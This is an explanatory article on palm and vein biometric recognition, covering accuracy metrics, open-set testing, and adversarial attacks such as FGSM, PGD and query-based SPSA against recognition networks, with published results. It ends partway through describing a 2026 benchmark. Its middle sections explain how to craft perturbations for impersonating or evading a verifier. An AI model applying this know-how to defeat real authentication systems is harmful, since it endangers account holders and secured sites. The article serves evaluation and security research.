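# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in palm and vein recognition, and why accuracy benchmarks miss security failures

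## How palm and vein recognition works and how its accuracy is scored

Palm and vein recognition are forms of biometrics, the practice of identifying people by their bodies. A palmprint system uses the long principal lines on the surface of the palm, the finer wrinkles and, if the camera is sharp enough, the friction ridges. A vein system uses infrared light to image the blood vessels under the skin of a finger, palm, wrist or the back of the hand. Both compare a new image with a stored record and now rely mostly on deep neural networks.

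Researchers usually judge these networks by their accuracy on ordinary test images, which is a reasonable measure of how often a system recognises cooperative people. But a system that guards a bank account or a locked door also has to withstand people trying to fool it, and ordinary test images include no such people. AGVBench, a 2026 benchmark of vein recognition models, measures how far accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to attack can diverge.

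### Where people use it

Most of the recent news about palm and vein recognition is about payment. In China, Tencent runs Weixin Palm Pay, which reads palmprint and palm veins together. Tencent's *Weixin Palm Pay Achieves First Application Outside The Chinese Mainland* describes wide use in retail, dining and transport, and a launch in Macao. Sites in 2024 included the Beijing airport express train, Shenzhen University and 7-Eleven shops in Guangdong, according to Biometric Update's *Tencent Cloud launches palm vein biometrics for contactless payments*. A February 2026 company press release, AAP's *Tencent Cloud and Treeal Partnership Brings Next-Gen PalmAI Service to Brazil*, announced the service's arrival in Brazil.

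Western payment firms are adding palm readers too. In September, McConvey (2026) reported in *Handwave, Visa integration enables linking of cards to palm biometrics for payments* that customers of the palm payment company Handwave can link Visa cards to their palms. In October, Jadhav (2026) reported in *PAX gives retailers control over face and palm biometric checkout* that an expanded arrangement between PAX and Wink lets shops customise face and palm checkout on compatible terminals.

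Amazon One, the largest American retail experiment with palm recognition, let customers pay with a palm. Amazon launched it in 2020 and expanded it to more than 500 Whole Foods shops in 2023. In January 2026 the company announced that it would end the retail service on June 3, citing "limited customer adoption", according to GeekWire's *Amazon is ending its palm ID system for retail, Amazon One* (2026). Patients could still use it to check in at existing healthcare sites "until further notice", a use that had begun only in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon bids farewell to palm biometrics, discontinues Amazon One for retail* (2026).

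Boom ID added palm recognition from Innovatrics to its mobile product in July 2026. Jadhav (2026), in *Boom ID integrates Innovatrics’ palm biometrics for mobile enterprise authorization*, lists secure access, visitor management and approval of high-value transactions among the uses. Patwardhan and Ramachandra (2026), in *OpenVeinNet*, note a growing use of finger-vein readers in banking. In early 2025, J.P. Morgan's head of payments called palm veins crucial to the bank's biometric plans, and terminals were then due in the United States later that year (Biometric Update, *Palm vein biometrics crucial to J.P. Morgan’s biometrics strategy, payments head says*).

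Tencent's Palm X checks palmprints with an ordinary phone or computer camera and needs no infrared equipment (Jadhav, September 2026, *Tencent takes palmprint verification to standard smartphone cameras*). That makes the technology far easier to deploy, but the system captures no vein image and relies on the user's own camera and lighting.

### From sensor to decision

A vein sensor shines near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red, onto or through the hand. Haemoglobin in the blood absorbs this light, so the veins appear as dark lines against paler tissue. A typical finger-vein setup, used to collect the public dataset MMCBNU-6000, has an array of 850-nanometre LEDs and a camera with a filter that passes only near-infrared light. A palmprint sensor can be a flatbed scanner, a dedicated contactless camera or a phone. According to *Deep Learning in Palmprint Recognition*, a survey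 by Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), capturing ridges requires a resolution above roughly 400 pixels per inch. At lower resolutions, the system relies on creases and general skin texture.

Software then crops the image to a region of interest, the patch that holds the useful pattern. For palms, a common method finds the valleys between the fingers and uses them to set up a coordinate system, so the crop covers the same part of the palm even if the hand has moved or turned. The cropped images are small, measuring 128 by 128 pixels in the widely used PolyU palmprint dataset.

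Cropping the palm from the image is easy to overlook when reading accuracy figures. *X-Palm* (Seyedmohammadi, Ng and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that pairs scanner images with phone images of the same hands. The researchers inspected every image by hand, and a person marked five anatomical points on each usable one before software cropped it. This is sensible for a benchmark because it isolates the recognition model. But a payment terminal has to find the palm by itself, so its errors will include bad crops that such a benchmark doesn't measure.

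The crop goes into a neural network, and from here there are two common designs.

In the first, the network has one output for each person it is trained to recognize. It computes a score *a* for each person, and the softmax function, *p*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ), turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the person with the highest probability. Adding a new user requires changing the network and training it again.

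The second design drops the list of people and produces an embedding, a vector of numbers that summarises the image. Training arranges these vectors so that two images of the same hand land close together and images of different hands land far apart. Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026), in *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, do this with a triplet loss. The loss takes an image (the anchor), another image of the same finger (the positive) and an image of a different finger (the negative), and computes

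max(0, *D*(anchor, positive) − *D*(anchor, negative) + *m*),

where *D* is distance and *m* is a margin, here 0.3. The loss is zero once the wrong finger lies at least 0.3 farther away than the right one. Until then, training keeps pushing the two apart.

To enrol someone, the system averages the embeddings of several images, rescales the result to length one and stores it as that person's template, **c**. For a new capture, it computes a unit-length embedding, **z**, and its cosine similarity with the template, which for unit vectors is the dot product *s* = **c** · **z**. A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. The system accepts the match if *s* reaches a threshold τ.

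The design of Pilarek and colleagues stores each template as a vector of 512 numbers. This takes about 2 kilobytes, so templates for a million people fit into roughly 2 gigabytes. Adding another person takes a single pass through the network. Such small templates and simple enrollment are close to a requirement for any service that signs up customers every day.

The comparison takes one of two forms. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the user claims an identity, for example with a card, and the system checks the hand against one template. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the user shows a hand and the system searches all the templates for the best match.

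### Strangers and the closed-set assumption

A closed-set test uses new images, but only of people whose hands appeared in the training data. The natural score for such a test is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model assigns to the right identity. Clean accuracy involves no threshold because the model always picks its best candidate.

An open-set test includes people who were neither in the training data nor enrolled as users. A classifier with one output per user has no output for an unknown person, so without an added rule it will identify a stranger as one of its users. An embedding system can reject a stranger when the highest similarity to any enrolled user is below the threshold τ.

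Pilarek and colleagues write that the vast majority of deep-learning methods for veins have undergone only closed-set evaluation, and they cite earlier systems that report above 99% accuracy that way. Such evaluation leaves out people who aren't in the training data. Even in a small office with a fixed staff, where everyone entitled to enter is in the training data, other people can walk up to the sensor.

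The size of the difference depends heavily on the data. Pilarek and colleagues kept about 30% of the people in each of four vein datasets out of training and enrolment, then measured rank-1 accuracy and equal error rate. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of images from enrolled people whose best-matching template is the right one, so it is the embedding system's version of clean accuracy. The equal error rate, defined fully in the next part, here measures how well similarity scores separate enrolled people from strangers; lower is better.

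| Dataset | Body part | Rank-1 accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCBNU-6000 | finger | 99.6% | 1.6% |
| FYO | wrist | 98.5% | 4.9% |
| Dorsal | back of hand | 99.6% | 13.4% |
| UTFVP | finger | 91.5% | 31.5% |

The first and third rows, which cover the finger veins of MMCBNU-6000 and the dorsal hand veins, have indistinguishable Rank-1 accuracy. But at the balanced threshold, the dorsal system accepts about one in seven strangers and rejects the same share of its own users, more than eight times the error rate for the finger veins.

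Palmprints show the same pattern. Seyedmohammadi and colleagues trained and tested CompNet, a palmprint network, on the CASIA-MS dataset and got 100% Rank-1 accuracy with an equal error rate of 9.1%. Both results are possible because Rank-1 accuracy only requires each image to match the right person best, while the equal error rate is measured with a single threshold for everyone. Suppose that Ann's new image scores 0.60 against her own template and 0.50 against Ben's, while Ben's scores 0.90 against his own and 0.70 against Ann's. Both images match the right person best, so Rank-1 accuracy is perfect. But a threshold of 0.60, which lets Ann in, also lets Ben pass as Ann with his 0.70, and any threshold high enough to stop him locks Ann out.

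Researchers use "open-set" in two different senses. Gao and colleagues use it to mean that the people in the test were absent from *training*, though all of them may have enrolled. One example in their survey is CCNet, another palmprint network. On the Tongji dataset, it reaches 100% accuracy and an equal error rate of 0.00004% when the people in the test were also in the training data. When it is trained on a different dataset, its equal error rate on Tongji rises to 2.2% or 3.2%, depending on the training dataset, while accuracy stays above 98%.

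The other meaning of "open-set" is that some people in the test never enrolled, and the system has to reject them. Patwardhan and Ramachandra tried both arrangements with their finger-vein model, always testing on a dataset not used in training. When half of the people were unenrolled, the equal error rate was 7.5% on one dataset (FV-USM) and 5.3% on another (PolyU). When everyone was enrolled, it was 7.4% and 5.2%. The similarity makes sense because both arrangements compare images of different fingers that the network has never seen. So the first thing to check about an "open-set" result is probably whether the test people were in the training data.

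### Two errors and one threshold

Any system with a threshold can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Many papers call it the false accept rate, or FAR. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two captures of the same person that the system wrongly rejects. Each has its own denominator:

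FMR = wrongly accepted impostor comparisons / all impostor comparisons

FNMR = wrongly rejected genuine comparisons / all genuine comparisons

A small invented example shows how they trade off. Ten genuine comparisons produce these similarity scores:

0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49

Ten impostor comparisons produce these:

0.63, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.32, 0.27, 0.21, 0.15, 0.08

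The two lists overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | FMR | Genuine users rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.57 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The model is the same in every row, and only the operator's choice of threshold changes. At a threshold of 0.57, both error rates are 10%, and this shared value is the equal error rate (EER). The EER is useful for comparing models because it summarizes the trade-off in one number. It is a poor guide to how a system will run, though, because hardly any bank would choose to accept impostors at the same rate as it rejects customers.

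An operator concerned with security first chooses a tolerable FMR, such as 1 in 10,000, then sets the threshold to meet it and measures the share of genuine users the system still accepts. This share is the true accept rate (TAR) at a fixed FMR, and it equals one minus the FNMR at that threshold. In the example, the TAR is 90% at an FMR of 10% and falls to 70% at the 0.70 threshold, where the system accepts no impostors.

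Real systems can fall off much more steeply. On MMCBNU-6000, with half of the people as strangers, the model of Patwardhan and Ramachandra has an EER of 4.0%, which sounds usable. Its TAR is 99.5% at an FMR of 10%, 75% at 1%, and 28% at 0.1%. An operator who insisted on the last of these would turn away nearly three genuine attempts in four. (All of this is for a model that had never seen images from that sensor; training on local data would very likely help.)

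The EER can rank two systems in the wrong order for an operator who requires a low FMR. On the dataset FV-300, an older hand-designed method called Maximum Curvature Points has an EER of 0.9%, better than the neural network's 3.5%. But at an FMR of 0.1%, the older method accepts 40% of genuine comparisons and the network accepts 58%. The uncertainty on the network's figure is wide, from 42% to 74%, so this reversal is only suggestive. Still, it illustrates why Patwardhan and Ramachandra report results at several fixed operating points alongside the EER.

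Accuracy can also mislead when it is computed over pairs of images, because impostor pairs can far outnumber genuine ones. Gao and colleagues give a formula that divides the number of correct acceptances and correct rejections by the total number of comparisons. Comparing every image in MMCBNU-6000 with every other gives 27,000 genuine pairs and 17,970,000 impostor pairs, so a system that rejected every pair would be 99.85% accurate by this formula. FMR and FNMR avoid this problem because FMR is computed only over impostor pairs and FNMR only over genuine pairs.

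Very low false match rates are also hard to measure. The smallest dataset that Patwardhan and Ramachandra use, VERA, has 440 images, which yield 96,360 impostor pairs. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about ten false matches among those pairs, and a rate of 1 in a million would mean less than one. Each image appears in hundreds of pairs, so they provide less evidence than 96,360 independent pairs would.

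A strict false match rate matters even more in one-to-many search. If a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given template and a shop has 10,000 enrolled customers, the stranger will match one of them on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. A rate that is acceptable when the customer also presents a card is therefore far too high when the hand is the only evidence. According to Jadhav, Palm X supports one-to-many matching only on a small scale, and the risk of false matches may be part of the reason.

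All of these numbers depend on how the images are captured. CompNet's perfect Rank-1 score on CASIA-MS came from images taken in a controlled setting. When Seyedmohammadi and colleagues tested the same trained network on X-Palm, which has varied phones, lighting and poses and includes wet or marked palms, Rank-1 accuracy dropped to 66% and the EER rose to 37%, even though no one was attacking the system. A clean-accuracy figure therefore describes performance with a particular camera and way of holding up a hand.

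### Who the impostors are

Each of the 17,970,000 impostor comparisons on MMCBNU-6000 is between two ordinary images from the dataset that show different fingers. The images came from research volunteers, none of whom was trying to pass as someone else.

A zero-effort impostor is someone who presents their own unaltered trait under another person's identity. Ordinary false match rates count only these attempts, so they estimate how often a model mistakes one person's hand for another's by chance. This matters because a system that makes such mistakes is unreliable even when nobody is trying to fool it. Zero-effort attempts are also the only impostor attempts that a dataset provides without extra work, which probably explains much of their dominance in published results.

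A deliberate attacker can do more than present a random hand. He can obtain an image of the victim's palm, hold a fake up to the sensor, or make small changes to a digital image, chosen to raise its similarity to the victim's template. An FMR of 1 in 10,000 sets no upper limit on how often these attacks will work. In the invented example above, the 0.70 threshold stopped every impostor because the highest-scoring one happened to score 0.63. An attacker who could add 0.08 to that score would be accepted.

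Papers on vein recognition often argue that veins are hard to copy. Pilarek and colleagues and Patwardhan and Ramachandra both say this in their introductions, reasoning that veins lie under the skin and are difficult to observe. That offers some protection against a person with a camera and a printer, but much less against someone who can alter the image after the sensor has captured it. Neither paper's error rates include either kind of attack. A stricter threshold would make both attacks somewhat harder, but how much harder depends on how far a deliberate change to the input can move the similarity score, which comparisons between ordinary images can't measure.

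## Adversarial perturbation and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by an amount too small to see, to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described such inputs for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found it hard to explain why a network that does well on new images would fail on near-copies of images it gets right. They tentatively suggested that these inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, even though one lies close to virtually every test image. If so, a high test score does not show whether a network is vulnerable to them.

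Adversarial perturbations can also fool vein recognition. *MsMemoryGAN* (Qin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows a palm-vein image that a network assigned to the right person with 98.9% confidence. After a change invisible to a human observer, the same network's confidence was 11.2% for the right person and 80.8% for someone else.

### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy averages over the test images as they come. For *N* images *x*ᵢ with correct identities *y*ᵢ, and a model whose answer is *f*(*x*),

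clean accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ],

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy lets an attacker add a perturbation δ to each image first:

robust accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ min **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ],

where the minimum runs over every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget. An image now counts only if no permitted change breaks it. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image alone is one of the attacker's options.

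Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the corresponding goal for training as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over images. *L* is the loss, a number that is large when the model assigns a low probability to the right answer. The attacker tries to find the inner maximum, while the defender tries to find the outer minimum. Adversarial training, or training a model on attacked images, is an attempt to solve both problems together.

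Researchers cannot check every δ. Even at ε = 1/255, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image, each pixel of a grey image can take up to three values, so an image with 50,176 pixels has up to 3^50,176 permitted versions. Instead, they run a particular attack and measure the share of images that the model still recognises correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

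The attack success rate is based on the errors under attack instead of the correct answers. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, one small network's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 16.8% under attack, so the attack caused errors on about 81% of the images that the network had first classified correctly. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, divides the number of successes by all attacked images instead, which gives 83% if images that were wrong from the start count as successes.

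Robust accuracy depends as much on the perturbation budget as on the attack. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image the same uniform grey, which defeats any classifier. Robust accuracy is therefore informative only for budgets that leave the person's hand recognisable in the image.

### The same attack on a verifier

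A verifier accepts an image *x* if the similarity **c** · **z**(*x*) between template and embedding reaches the threshold τ. An attacker can want two different things from it:

- Evasion pushes the embedding away from the attacker's own template, until **c**(own) · **z**(*x* + δ) < τ.
- Impersonation pulls the embedding towards a victim's template, until **c**(victim) · **z**(*x* + δ) ≥ τ.

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call evasion "obfuscation". For a classifier, the nearest equivalents are an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack, which succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose.

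Impersonation usually requires a larger change to the embedding than evasion does. In an invented example, the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.70, or an angle of about 46° between embedding and template. A genuine image with a similarity of 0.85 sits at 32°, so evasion has to turn its embedding by at least 14°. A stranger's image with a similarity of 0.10 to the victim's template sits at 84°, so impersonation has to turn it by at least 39°. The pixel change needed for each degree depends on the network. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier.

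For this reason a verifier needs two robust error rates: the false non-match rate when an attacker may alter each genuine image within ε, and the false match rate when an attacker may alter each impostor image within ε. The false match rate matters most for a bank or a locked door. Evading a match does little for a thief at a payment terminal, but it matters where an agency searches its records to stop one person from obtaining several passports or driving licences under different names.

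### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest widely used attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss for the correct identity. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally supplies gradients for training, then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel: how much the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

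*x*(adv) = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

If three pixels have gradients of 0.8, −0.002 and 0.1, the attacker changes them by +ε, −ε and +ε. The second pixel hardly affects the loss, but the budget limits each pixel separately, so there is no reason to change it by less than ε. Last, the attacker clips any value outside the valid brightness range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes this practical step in its account of the method.

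To attack a verifier, the attacker replaces the loss with a similarity. To impersonate a victim, the attacker adds ε times the sign of the gradient of **c**(victim) · **z**(*x*) to *x*. To evade recognition, the attacker subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of **c**(own) · **z**(*x*) from *x*.

A single-step attack can make a network misclassify most images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to 99.2% clean accuracy on the same dataset, and FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. These perturbations are large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are almost pure black and white. Vein images consist of faint grey lines on grey tissue, so a change of 0.25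 would be easy to see.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose a model computes its score for a person as a weighted sum of the pixels, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. A 224 × 224 image, a common input size, has *n* = 50,176 pixels. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, with some of each, and let ε be 1/255.

An attacker who knows the weights brightens each pixel with a positive weight by one level and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by one level. Every pixel then contributes in the same direction, and the score moves by

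*n* × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97.

Now choose the direction for each pixel by tossing a coin. The contributions have the same size as before, but about half of them cancel the other half. The expected change is zero, and the typical change (the standard deviation) is

√*n* × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.009.

The coordinated change is √*n* = 224 times larger, although no pixel changes by more and the two altered images look equally close to the original.

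Suppose the score must shift by 0.1 to change the model's answer. Random noise of this size would do that only if its effect on the score were more than eleven standard deviations from average, which in practice never happens. An attacker needs to change only 2,550 well-chosen pixels, 5% of the image, by one brightness level each. A model can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail under attack.

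The gap widens with image size because the coordinated effect grows with the number of pixels and the random effect only with the square root of that number. For a 128 × 128 palm crop with the same weights, the coordinated effect is 0.64 and the random effect is 0.005, a ratio of 128.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. For a linear binary classifier like this one, FGSM computes the most damaging permitted change exactly.

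A neural network that misclassified 89.4% of adversarially perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2% after training on images with random changes of ±ε in each pixel. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%, so the direction of the changes seen in training mattered far more than their size.

Researchers disagree about how well the linear picture explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the study counted the pieces between an image and its attacked version. There were many, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. However, Mądry and colleagues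 report that for small ε the loss is often linear enough for a single step to do nearly as well as many steps. The argument that thousands of small contributions add up probably still holds, since it requires only that the gradient remain a rough guide over a short distance. But the linear explanation looks too simple to fully account for why trained networks fail.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

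Where the loss surface bends, the gradient at the original image soon stops being a good guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget and repeat

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π( *x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*ᵗ, *y*)) ).

The step size is α. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π sets it to the nearest permitted value.

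For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they used seven steps of 2 brightness levels and a budget of 8 levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel originally at brightness 120 can then range from 112 to 128. Suppose it starts at 125 and its gradient is positive. The first step takes it to 127. The second takes it to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. If changes to other pixels have by then turned its gradient negative, the third step lowers it to 126, a correction that FGSM cannot make.

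The attack's steps have to be large enough, or numerous enough, to use the full perturbation budget, ε. On MNIST, the researchers set ε = 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01, which add up to 0.4. Ten such steps would move a pixel by at most 0.1, so the resulting accuracy would be weak evidence of robustness at 0.3.

Accuracy usually falls as an attack takes more steps. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and, under attacks with the same perturbation budget, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A figure for robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack is also reported.

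To test whether a more sophisticated attack could do much better than PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they granted that isolated, more damaging points might exist. This is good evidence for the networks they studied, but it doesn't carry over to a model whose gradients are misleading, a defect known as gradient masking.

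### What the attacker knows and where the change enters

Computing the gradient for FGSM or PGD requires the model's weights, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. Companies rarely publish their weights, as Kilany and Mahfouz note, but a designer can't count on the weights staying secret for as long as a product is in use. A white-box test also comes closest to the worst case in the definition of robust accuracy.

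An attacker without the weights can train a similar model, attack that one and hope that the altered images also fool the target. Such a transfer attack tends to be weaker, and how much weaker depends on the similarity between the two models. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD, computing the gradients on three different networks:

| Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy of the target |
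|---|---|
| The target itself | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

The last figure is barely below the clean accuracy of 87.3%. Models without adversarial training are easier to attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to generate adversarial images of digits, a network without such training misclassified 40.9% of them.

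Transfer attacks also work against face recognition. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes an attack that generates whole faces instead of making small changes to existing ones. With full access to the model, the attack's success rate was mostly above 90% and never below 80%. On other models, it ranged from 33% to 97% depending on the setting.

The third kind of attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. One query-based method, SPSA, estimates the gradient from these outputs. The attacker shifts all pixels by a small random pattern, then by its reverse, and compares the two outputs. The differences, averaged over many patterns, approximate the gradient, which the attacker can then use much as in PGD. On a real terminal, a similarity score would help the attacker far more than the word "declined", and a limit on attempts would slow the attack.

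The names for these attackers vary. Kilany and Mahfouz use "black-box" for transfer attacks, while Qin and colleagues use it mainly for query attacks. Guo and colleagues use it for both and add a "grey-box" category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights.

The attacker also has to get the change into the system. A digital attack alters the pixels directly, so the attacker needs a way to insert an image after the sensor, for example by tampering with an app or the connection to a server. The results in this section all concern digital images. A physical attack goes through the camera, so it must work despite changes in lighting, angle and distance, and despite the limits of printing. A change of one brightness level would almost certainly disappear in camera noise. Physical attacks therefore use larger and more visible changes, such as the printed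 patches that *CAAP* (2026) designs for palmprint systems.

### Attacks on palm-vein images

*Transformer Based Defense GAN Against Palm-Vein Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) tested a defence against general-purpose white-box and black-box attacks on palm-vein networks, using three public vein datasets. *Multi-Spectral Palmprints joint Attack and Defense with Adversarial Examples Learning* (2023) presented an attack designed for palm images taken at several wavelengths.

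In *Decoupling visual and identity features for adversarial palm-vein image attack*, Yang, Wong and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no earlier study devoted to attacks on palm-vein images. Given the 2023 work, this is best read as a claim about attacks designed specifically for palm veins. Their method trains a second network to alter the images. This network extracts features from a palm-vein image at several scales and processes them along two paths, using attention modules to weight some features more than others. It then rebuilds the image under two training losses, one for keeping the image's appearance and one for removing the owner's identity. They report that the attack was effective in white-box and black-box experiments on three databases. Removing an identity is evasion, so this doesn't establish that an attacker could pass as a chosen victim.

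Unlike PGD, a trained generator of this kind can alter a new image in one pass, without access to the target model's gradients. *An enhanced palmprint adversarial attack against visible and invisible features* applies a related idea to palmprints by concentrating on the palm's main lines and on less visible features.

Qin and colleagues give detailed figures for the general-purpose attacks. They trained eight recognition networks on a palm-vein dataset from Tongji University, which has 20 images of each of 600 palms. They used 15 images of each palm for training and enrolment and five for testing, so the test was closed-set. The table gives results for six of the networks at the larger of the two budgets used for each.

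| Network | Clean accuracy | ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer v2 | 99.7% | 0.015 | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| ViT | 97.3% | 0.015 | 40.1% | 31.8% |
| Res2Net50 | 97.8% | 0.015 | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| PV-CNN | 99.8% | 0.05 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| FVRAS-Net | 99.7% | 0.05 | 40.7% | 55.3% |
| FV-CNN | 95.3% | 0.05 | 2.2% | 65.1% |

The first three models in the table are general image-recognition networks, and the other three come from vein research. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of the other results in the table. PV-CNN and FVRAS-Net differ by 0.1 percentage points on clean images but by 27 points under FGSM with the same perturbation budget. Swin v2's accuracy falls from 99.7% to 10.2% when each pixel changes by at most about four brightness levels out of 255.

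In the last three rows, PGD leaves FV-CNN at 65.1% accuracy, while FGSM, which takes a single step, leaves it at 2.2%. This is odd because PGD should do at least about as much damage as FGSM. The most likely explanation is that PGD took too few steps or steps that were too small. Whatever the cause, FV-CNN's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 2.2%, because an image counts as a failure if any attack on it succeeds. The PGD accuracies for the other two vein networks are probably too high as well.

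The query attack, SPSA, also worked, but with larger changes. On the same dataset, budgets of 0.1 or 0.2 reduced the average accuracy of the eight networks from 97.9% to 64.7%. ViT fell to 35.6% and FVRAS-Net to 37.1%. On a second dataset, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, SPSA with a budget of ε = 0.3 reduced Swin v2's accuracy from 99.1% to 1.1%. That budget allows changes of almost a third of the brightness range, so the result is weak evidence of how the network handles changes nobody would notice.

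All of these figures count any wrong identity as an error, so they measure how easily an attacker can make a system fail to recognise someone. The rate of successful impersonation would very likely be lower.

### Dirt, water and heat

The word "robust" also describes systems that cope with bad lighting, sweat or dirt. That kind of robustness concerns an average over conditions that occur by themselves:

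accuracy under corruption = average over images *x* and conditions *k* of **1**[*f*(*k*(*x*)) = *y*],

where *k*(*x*) is the image as condition *k* would have produced it. Nobody chooses the condition to suit the model.

*Video-Based Palm-Vein Authentication under Challenging Conditions* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of robustness with a new Columbia University dataset of 5,049 two-second infrared clips from 109 people. The researchers recorded each palm clean, warmed above 38.5°C with a heat pad, sprayed with water, and dirtied with soil. In every condition, people rotated the palm by up to about 60° and varied its distance from the camera between 5 and 30 centimetres.

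The researchers tested 21 existing recognition models on palms that were not in the training data, enrolling each palm from a clip taken in favourable conditions. The mean equal error rate rose from 4.1% on clean palms to 17.4% on dirty ones. The table lists the equal error rates of three of these models and of the researchers' own method.

| Model | Clean | Warm | Wet | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
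| RSNet (made for palm veins) | 3.3% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Swin-T (general image network) | 3.4% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 15.8% |
| NAN (combines several frames) | 1.6% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 9.6% |

With the threshold set for a false match rate of 1%, RSNet accepted 94% of genuine attempts with clean palms and 53% with dirty ones. An operator who kept to that rate would mostly see dirt as a problem because it locks out customers.

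The test used left palms for training and right palms for testing, a weakness because the same people appeared in both sets. Yan and colleagues repeated it on four models with different people in the training and test sets. RSNet's result went from 4.7% on clean palms to 22.3% on dirty ones, and the order of the averages stayed the same.

Neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. A model that withstands PGD at a budget of 0.015 may still fail on a dirty hand, because soil can hide whole regions of the vein pattern, a far larger change than that budget permits. A method that helps with dirt can also fail to stop an attack. Yan and colleagues lowered their method's mean equal error rate from 4.5% to 3.3% by averaging over four frames spread across the clip instead of using one. This helps because a reflection or blur in one frame is often missing from the next. But an attacker who controls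 the digital video can shift every frame in the same direction, and averaging doesn't cancel those coordinated changes, as in the linear example.

Training can also favour one kind of robustness over the other. *AGVBench* (2026) reports that the ways of altering training images that help vein models most with corrupted images can differ from those that help most under attack.

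## What a 2026 benchmark of vein recognition models found

Developers of vein recognition rarely have many images of each hand, so they often use data augmentation, which means altering the images they do have to give a network more variety to learn from. *AGVBench*, published in July 2026, compares 30 augmentation methods. It measures accuracy on ordinary images and then tests many of the same networks against attacks. The methods that produced the most accurate networks usually did not make them harder to fool.

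### What the benchmark compares

The researchers trained seven neural networks. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 are general image recognition models. Both are convolutional networks, which detect local patterns and combine them into larger ones. ViT-S and Swin-T are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. FVRASNet, AMPVNet and StarLKNet-S come from vein research.

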